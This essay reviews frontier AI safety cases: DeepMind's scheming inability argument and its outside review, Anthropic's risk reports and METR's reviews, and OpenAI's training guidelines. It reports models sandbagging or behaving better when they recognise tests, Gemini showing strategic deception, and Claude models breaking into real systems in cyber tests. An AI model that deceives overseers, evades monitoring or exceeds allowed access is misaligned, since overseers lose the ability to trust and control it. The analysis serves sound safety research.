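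## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case and its outside review

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of its leading models, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The safety case is an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Phuong and colleagues allowed that the model might be misaligned, meaning that it might have such goals, but argued that it lacked the ability to do severe harm in pursuit of them.

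In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out DeepMind's argument step by step and looked for flaws in it. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to create.

### Two necessary abilities

The top-level claim is that the model, in use inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The review traces it to two supporting claims:

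- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use the relevant details of one's setting. If both claims are true, the top-level claim follows deductively, so the only doubt is whether those two claims are true.

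Phuong and colleagues based the high bar for stealth on a comparison with employees. They wrote that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If a company oversees its AI model at least as closely, and the model resembles a person in the relevant ways, the model would have to be as stealthy as those few people to succeed.

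The researchers supported the claim about Gemini with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model handles customer-support requests and can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks on it. In one awareness test, the model can finish its task only if it notices that a setting limits the length of its answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably pass the awareness tests and did poorly on the hardest stealth tests. But humans did better than the model on only three of the five stealth tests. In a test of whether models could steer people towards bad decisions, the models succeeded undetected 35% to 56% of the time. Phuong and colleagues warned that their human scores "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and called some thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

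The argument appears to have a safety margin, because it still holds if the model has one of the two abilities. Suppose an assessor has a 10% doubt that both abilities are necessary, and a 10% doubt about the verdict of each set of tests. If the two verdicts are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, and the total doubt is about 11%. If a single cause would make both wrong, that chance is 10%, and the total is 19%. Sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms, could be such a cause. More testing would not reduce the doubt about whether both abilities are necessary.

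### The doubts that DeepMind listed itself

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, ten of which Phuong and colleagues had already noted. Five of those ten concern the comparison with employees. A model might need less stealth than a person because it works too fast for anyone to check, has more opportunities to do harm, or writes code that no human understands. The company might also oversee the model less strictly than its staff, because the model produces too much code to read or because strict oversight costs money.

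The other five concern the tests. They might be too hard or too specific to predict what the model would do in real work, and the human scores came from very few people. The model might also have recognised the tests and underperformed, or it might do better later with improved supporting software.

Phuong and colleagues considered these defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. They did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why the company should accept them, so the defeaters do not yet count as residual doubts.

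### What the reviewers could not find

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, but they struggled to establish exactly what it covered.

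Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". In another paper, DeepMind had left it to society to set the threshold for severe harm. The reviewers therefore defined severe harm themselves, as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers also found no model of the system. The claim might apply to the language model alone, or to the model together with its memory, tools and monitors. They drew their own diagram with eleven components, and DeepMind's tests had examined only one of them. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to DeepMind's own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain services with billions of users.

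The main text of the review treats the period of validity as missing, but an appendix acknowledges that Phuong and colleagues did give one. They expected the case to cover immediate successors within four months, but they named no measurement that would end that period sooner. This is a serious gap because DeepMind was trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings, and the case depends on their being bad at both. With a trigger level, such as a fixed number of passes on the awareness tests, DeepMind would have known when to stop relying on the argument.

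### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's diagram of the argument includes the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm and cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence. The reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning for this claim, so they looked for counterexamples.

Two software failures caused large losses without any exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in Britain alone at up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

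The CrowdStrike outage rebuts the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital does not, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. They still cast doubt on how much stealth a saboteur needs, because checks that miss an honest mistake might also miss the same change made deliberately. The Société Générale affair, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is a closer match. A junior trader deliberately hid bets that cost the French bank about €4.9 billion in 2008. Nobody can say whether he had top human-level stealth, because the term has not been defined.

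The evidence that a model needs basic situational awareness was also weak. DeepMind cited two works as expert consensus. The reviewers agreed that both show why awareness matters for deliberate scheming, but neither establishes how much a model would need. One also discusses alignment failures that require no awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its developers reward it.

The reviewers also described routes to severe harm that involve no scheming. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent too much access, and a colleague might approve the agent's faulty change. Such routes defeat the broad top-level claim in DeepMind's diagram, but not the narrower claim about scheming in the text. DeepMind could answer this objection by rewording the diagram.

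### Grading the evidence in words

To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They answered on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They avoided numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Evidence on stealth | Evidence on situational awareness |
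|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. If a model with basic awareness had an even chance of failing each test, it would fail all of eleven independent tests about once in 2,000 attempts, but all of three once in eight. Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim, and two others counted slightly against it.

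The two reviewers who did this grading found it a useful discipline but reported that its outputs "were not directly useful". The grades avoid the false precision of the confidence figures for the cyber template. But a decision-maker can't tell from them whether weak evidence is enough, because that depends on how sure the decision-maker was beforehand. If weak confirmation means that the results are twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, an assessor who was 50% sure of the claim should become 67% sure, and one who was 90% sure should become 95% sure.

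### The three counter-cases

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which in this review are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The counter-cases undercut DeepMind's claim but do not rebut it, because the reviewers did not try to show that Gemini would cause severe harm.

One counter-case concerns the use of test results. Poor scores set only a lower bound on what a model can do, and Phuong and colleagues had taken no measures against sandbagging. Relying on the tests is also circular, because a model aware enough to recognise a test could hide that awareness.

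Another criticism concerns human oversight. DeepMind had not described who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly they can act. People who review automated work get tired and learn to trust it too much. If AI models also help write the software that monitors them, the monitoring is not independent.

The remaining counter-case is that DeepMind assessed only the product. In aviation and nuclear power, a safety assessment also covers the organisation, including how it controls changes, whether it checks its test equipment and whether its safety staff can block a release.

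The counter-case about oversight is the most damaging, because better test scores cannot repair the premise it attacks and DeepMind had already conceded much of the argument. In the counter-case about testing, the reviewers ask for too much in places. They criticise the absence of a proof that the model was not sandbagging, but no test could provide one. They also cite failure probabilities of around one in a billion as the usual requirement where failure could cause severe harm, but do not show why that figure should apply here. British regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 for Sizewell B's primary protection system because a second system backed it up.

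### Research exercise or deployment decision

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything, but they judged it by the standard of a deployment decision. This may have been unfair to the 2025 paper. In the September 2025 edition of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's policy for managing severe risks, the thresholds for misalignment were "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and DeepMind had not tied them to explicit criteria for accepting risk. However, DeepMind had cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document that describes the model to users.

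Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is better evidence that the stricter standard was appropriate. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro showed a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. The report describes the approach as exploratory, but an argument that a company uses to discount a warning about a model it is releasing should meet the standard of a safety case.

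The reviewers had their own biases, since they deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe and judged the case by a method that one of them had helped to create. Some of their complaints, such as the missing side-claims, are partly about format. However, team members had noticed many of the main problems on a first reading, before the structured analysis began. Those findings do not depend on the method, but this also suggests that the method contributed less than the review implies.

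### Later Gemini models

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review, but it had repeated the tests on a near-final version of Gemini 3 Pro, which passed three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. DeepMind concluded that the model did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Staff also searched the test records for sandbagging, automatically and by hand. They found several cases in which the model recognised that the setting was artificial, but none in which it deliberately underperformed. The review's complaint about sandbagging was therefore partly out of date, though such a search could miss underperformance that leaves no trace in the model's written reasoning.

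Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, resolves one ambiguity by defining internal deployment as release to Google employees. It also makes stealth and situational awareness a formal threshold. When a model reaches that threshold, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from sensitive uses inside the company. The framework requires a full safety case only at higher thresholds, which concern how far AI speeds up or automates AI research.

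A model above the new threshold can still be acceptable if DeepMind judges that it is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The 2025 case avoided arguing from a model's tendencies. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the tester tried harder to provoke them. Reasoning related to scheming was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised the tests and usually behaved better when they did, so they could misbehave more often in situations they believe are real.

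### A robotics firm's case

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's case. They considered whether RobotCorp, a hypothetical company whose robots share workspaces with people, could let a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 write the robots' software. Manufacturers often rely on a supplier's safety evidence for a component in this way.

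The attempt to apply DeepMind's argument to RobotCorp failed because the argument assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. DeepMind's $1 billion threshold for severe harm was also 100 times the loss that RobotCorp would tolerate. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the inability case was really a control case, which relies on safeguards around the model.

They therefore drafted a new case. Its top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The team divided this limit among human malice (1 in 20,000), mistakes (1 in 40,000) and scheming (1 in 40,000).

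Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters for this draft, and 11 concern the argument inherited from DeepMind, which they plan to remove. Another defeater is that nobody had derived the target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed anyone's confidence in it. A clean record could not support the target, because the formula for failure-free tests would require 30,000 three-month periods without harm for 95% confidence. The target may also not be strict enough. If 1,000 companies each just met it, one of them would cause unacceptable harm about every two and a half years. The claim is also ambiguous, because the team counts harm over the robots' whole lifetime, not just over three months.

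The team chose a number without deriving it, which is awkward because some of its members criticized DeepMind for leaving risks unquantified. But the team recorded the problem as an open defeater, so a later reviewer will know to challenge the figure.

Their condition for validity is much better than DeepMind's. The claim applies to a particular model version, its supporting software and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until the new combination has passed its checks. The team also withdrew the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on employees. They replaced it with a measure RobotCorp could take, the proportion of deliberately planted harmful changes that its checks catch. They have not yet set a value for it.

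Most of the evidence for the new safeguards did not exist, so the team changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for the safeguards and the evidence. Unlike the raised review levels at Nicoll Highway, this change keeps the agent out of use until the evidence exists.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that inability arguments will remain viable for the most capable models. They want AI developers to give customers the kind of safety information that suppliers in other industries provide, including conditions of use, known failure modes and test results for an identified version. They say developers of the leading models do not yet supply safety cases that customers can build on.

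## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has rated a similar danger for several increasingly capable models, so outsiders can follow its estimate from one report to the next. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks, has reviewed most of these reports.

### From "very low" to "low"

The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote it as practice for duties that might arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

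By February 2026, Anthropic had committed to writing a risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic explained that it did not want compliance with its policy to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do.

| Date | Models | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
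| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In April the risk rose but stayed in the same category. Anthropic warned then that it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low.

The 186-page report of August 2026 covers the period up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a claim-by-claim commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the report's claims still lead to a rating of "very low" for the main group of risks, but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Anthropic also said the evidence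 could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

Greater uncertainty is a sound reason to raise a risk rating. Ord and colleagues showed that a small chance that a low estimate is badly wrong can outweigh the estimate itself. Because Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, the older rating is defensible only if the added uncertainty is small.

### The break-ins as evidence

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions there.

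Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts recorded a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into someone else's system. Anthropic therefore did not know about this break-in when it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low" in February.

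Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test the search well. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

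Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later retreated from that position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security but also identifies two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later explanation is more convincing because the misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they kept attacking despite signs that the systems were real.

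None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, so they do not rebut a rating of "very low", but they undercut the assumption that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz points out that the company did not notice them until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The August report counts the monitoring of tests among its safeguards, so this failure matters even though the four break-ins Anthropic analysed all happened in tests built by one outside partner, not in its everyday work. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four, which should have made them easier to notice.

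The August report also corrected a mistake about another safeguard. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in these filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap was open when Anthropic published its February report.

### How the August report builds its rating

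Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the danger by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is any kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so tests should normally reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type,

risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of harm not prevented

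and the total is the sum over the types. Anthropic fills in the factors with words:

| Type of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Not rated separately | Low | Likely |

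This calculation covers eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code for a later model to exploit, and escaping from the company's control. Two further claims deal with everything else. One is that the list is sufficient, and the other is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low.

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as accounting but doubts that the categories separate the dangers usefully. A model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it. That counts as context-dependent, yet it could affect nearly all of the model's real work. He also rejects the claim that the eight routes are sufficient. Anthropic designed its defences with those routes in mind, so success against them is weak evidence about unlisted routes. The Nimrod's analysts would have faced the same difficulty if they had claimed their list of hazards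 was complete.

Anthropic argues that it would prevent most harm because a misaligned model would probably have to make several attempts, monitoring would cover many of them, and staff would need to notice only one. If monitoring has an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50. But if all 50 attempts fall into the same blind spot, the number of attempts makes no difference. Anthropic's first search for break-ins had this kind of blind spot and missed a whole set of transcripts.

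### What verbal ratings can support

The report's claims use words such as "low" and "unlikely" without giving numerical ranges for them. The definitions that Mowshowitz discusses cover kinds of misalignment, not degrees of probability. Other organisations define such words numerically, but their ranges differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%, while the standard for American intelligence analysts defines it as 5% to 20%.

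Multiplying the terms widens the differences. Suppose two readers accept everything Anthropic says about unknown pervasive misalignment. The first takes "very unlikely" to mean 1%, assumes a 5% chance that such misalignment would lead to a catastrophe if nobody intervened, and thinks Anthropic would fail to intervene 20% of the time. The second reader's figures are 15%, 50% and 45%. The first calculates a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the second about 1 in 30. The wording doesn't show which of them has understood it correctly.

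Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and a sum of risks cannot be smaller than any of its parts. As Mowshowitz notes, the total risk must therefore be at least "low", whatever the other claims establish. If Anthropic uses the word consistently, its argument could not have supported a rating of "very low" for the total risk, even without the break-ins.

Anthropic also combines words when it argues that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It gives four reasons, which by themselves make such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely":

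- Earlier models showed no sign of it.
- Staff who deliberately trained misaligned models found the results easy to spot.
- The training of the current models probably did not produce it.
- Tests of the current models did not reveal it.

Four reasons of moderate strength can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. If an assessor starts at even odds of misalignment and each reason divides those odds by four, the probability of misalignment falls to about 0.4%. If all four reasons repeat the same evidence, it falls only to 20%.

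At least two of the arguments, those based on the behaviour of earlier models and on test results, are reassuring only if a misaligned model could not have hidden its misalignment. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without being detected. In the report's limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that this claim could be wrong and accepts that many of its other claims would then fail too.

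A false premise would act like a common-cause failure, raising several factors at once. The following invented figures leave out the size of the harm:

| | Covert capabilities weak | Covert capabilities strong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of unknown severe misalignment | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that Anthropic fails to prevent harm | 10% | 80% |
| Product of the last two | 0.1% | 16% |

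Weighting the two products by their probabilities gives an overall risk of about 1.7%. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying the averages would give only 0.5%. About 95% of the 1.7% comes from the case in which covert capabilities are strong, so halving the probability of that case would nearly halve the risk. Better evidence for the other claims would barely reduce the risk if that evidence also assumed that models cannot act covertly.

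The evidence for the premise comes largely from tests in which models were poor at reasoning without leaving traces and at disguising their actions. As with DeepMind's inability case, a model with strong covert capabilities might have hidden them in those tests. Mowshowitz still thinks the premise is probably true for now. He disagrees more strongly with the claim that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment had escaped every test, Anthropic's understanding of its models would be badly wrong, and its safeguards would probably fail too.

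Verbal ratings are adequate for recording that one model seems more dangerous than the last. They are much less suitable when an estimate is the product of several factors, because readers cannot check the multiplication. Anthropic could keep the verbal ratings and publish a numerical range for each.

### What METR could see

METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report, along with other material, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic (2025) also asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate, and edited the report in response to reviews. METR agreed with the rating, but it was critiquing Anthropic's case rather than making an independent assessment.

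In March 2026 METR published two reviews of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one of the original version of 11 February and one of a revised version METR received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR expected the public version to change to match the revised one. It kept both reviews available, which let readers see what the report was like before it was corrected.

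METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development (R&D). The danger is that AI systems take over the work of developing new technology, including better AI. Anthropic rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low, citing a survey of its staff's use of the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of the work.

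Even a well-designed survey of this kind is limited by its sample size, and the staff could be wrong. If none of 20 randomly chosen employees thinks that a model can replace a researcher, up to 14% of the whole staff could still think so, at 95% confidence.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR thus undercut Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion. The tests are the better evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the verdict did not cover Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had assessed in April.

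Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the August report's section on misalignment a shorter review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its reasoning but have little chance of finding an incident that its authors missed.

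Anthropic had the right to redact that review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments. A favourable review is no less credible because of the veto, since the company would have allowed its publication anyway. But the absence of an unfavourable review proves nothing, and reviewers might soften their criticism to avoid a veto. METR's blunt review in May suggests that it was willing to criticise Anthropic in public.

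The terms for a more thorough study, published in November, allowed Anthropic to redact non-public information and METR to disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where experts might disagree. In METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies including Anthropic, redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

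### The changed thresholds

A rating has practical consequences when it is tied to a threshold that obliges the company to act. Three new versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026). The August report describes changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

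Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic replaced fairly simple statements with more detailed ones. The weapons threshold now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He considers this substitution the most important route to such a weapon but worries that Anthropic will overlook others. The new research threshold refers to a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI assistance, and he finds it harder to understand but acceptable.

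His main objection is to any change to a threshold that a model may be about to cross. He expects any leading company to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that a company with good evidence may sometimes relax its rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to set strict ones. But he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think crossing it "should not count", because people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons not to count it.

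The builders at Nicoll Highway raised their review levels after readings had exceeded them. Anthropic's change would be comparable only if a model had reached or nearly reached the old threshold when the wording changed, which is hard to establish. In February, Anthropic had described judgements about the research threshold as difficult and subjective, so a more precise threshold could be an improvement. Anthropic could address the suspicion that the two cases are alike by assessing each new model against both the old and new wording for a time.

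The new threshold is precisely worded, but it is still unsettled whether the models of July 2026 crossed it. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic judged that progress had not doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's two judgements are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But a threshold cannot work as a trigger level if well-informed people can't agree whether a model has passed it.

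Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticises a broader change. He says the third version of the policy, already in use in April, dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance of safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reprints a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility and lists costly decisions the company made for safety, such as delaying a Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but they do not replace the commitment, because outsiders cannot predict what a flexible company will do when a rating next rises.

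### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Anthropic's August report appeared a month after the period it covered. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their capabilities grow.

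Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary, describes the proposed procedure. Someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff fail to acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem might invalidate the case.

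The compulsory dissent gives someone the job of finding defeaters, which nobody had on the Nimrod project. The automatic pause is a true trigger level, because OpenAI fixes the time limit and the response in advance. However, the pause is triggered by an unanswered alert rather than a high estimate of risk, so a run could continue if staff acknowledge the alert but misjudge it. The leaders who hold the vetoes also work for the company that wants the model. The guidelines partly address this by giving internal oversight bodies access to the safety cases and requiring OpenAI to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published them.

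## The dispute over applying engineering practice to AI

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's safety case partly by the standards of aviation and nuclear power. Researchers disagree about whether those standards suit AI models and whether AI companies have adopted much more than the vocabulary.

### Safety cases without the safety engineering

AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to the industries that already use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that this is a good reason only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. They think AI developers have left most of those methods out.

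In safety-critical industries such as aerospace, engineers start work on the safety case when they start the design. They define the system, list the events that could cause harm, and judge how likely and severe each one is. They eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the others, and record who accepts the remaining risk. AI safety cases tend to start after training, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because the tests revealed no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where engineers rely on safe design decisions throughout development and treat tests, such as those for bird strikes, as one step among many.

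For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the proposed process would start with removing dangerous facts from the training data. The developer cannot remove them all, so it would also train the model to refuse requests for help with such weapons, add safeguards for requests that still get through, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports this emphasis on the whole life of a system. The company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

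Even with earlier hazard analysis, developers would still have to rely on tests. Feakins and colleagues' example of risk reduction is a training method that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The researchers who tested it also found that it made models more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which accounted for some of the improvement.

The principle of reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable is also hard to apply to AI. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction seems infinite, which would make even a tiny chance of it an infinite risk. They suggest using the principle because it lets an operator stop adding precautions when further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth. But no cost is excessive compared with an infinite loss, so an operator can't use the principle to decide when to stop until someone puts a finite value on the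 loss.

### Assuring the system around the model

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should shift their effort away from the model, treat it as an untrusted component, and check its actions from outside. They call aligning an opaque model "an intractable problem" and argue that testing cannot make up for not knowing how a system works and fails.

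Suppose a model steers a warehouse robot, and a simple program stops the robot when a person comes too close. If the model makes a dangerous move on 1 task in 1,000, and the program misses 1 dangerous move in 10,000, an accident happens on 1 task in 10 million. By the rule for failure-free tests, it takes about 51,000 tests to demonstrate the two figures separately, compared with 46 million to demonstrate the accident rate of the robot as a whole. The tests of the program must use the kinds of dangerous move that the model makes.

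This argument is strong for a system with one purpose, because its designers can list the possible harms and work out how reliable each part must be. It is weaker for a general-purpose agent that writes software or answers letters. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour is hard to specify for such an agent, and that the check may itself need AI. A model and an AI monitor with similar training may share blind spots, so multiplying their failure rates could understate the risk.

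In October 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby also dismissed AI takeover as a remote threat that distracts regulators. That view is harder to defend after the break-ins of 2026, although none of them came close to a catastrophe.

### Whether companies would write good safety cases

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are more hopeful. Benjamin Hilton, Marie Buhl and two colleagues argued in 2025 that safety cases could work for frontier models, and listed the problems still to be solved, including which hazards a case should cover, what its top-level claim should be, and whether current training encourages deception. Safety cases are attractive because they let developers choose their method. A developer can use an inability argument while its models are weak and switch to one based on safeguards when the models become dangerous.

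Feakins and colleagues object to the institute's proposal to write separate cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the reverse is more plausible, and the Nimrod inquiry's findings support their view. Both groups want developers to have safety cases, but they disagree about how to build them.

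Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control misaligned AI, doubts that better methods would be enough. He argued in January 2025 that if AI matches top human experts within a few years, companies are unlikely to produce a high-assurance case (a thorough argument that the risk of catastrophe is very low) and unlikely to stop if they cannot. He also worried that writing such cases would damage honest reasoning, since employees would be arguing for a conclusion their employer needed. He would rather they gather evidence about the risk.

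Events since Greenblatt's forecast mostly support it. OpenAI still describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Feakins and colleagues answer the worry about reasoning by saying that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence. That is true of the method, but the Nimrod team also kept a list of hazards and still reached the answer it expected. However, Greenblatt's forecast concerns what companies will do voluntarily, so it is a weaker objection to a law that forbids them to proceed without an adequate case.

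### Little failure history

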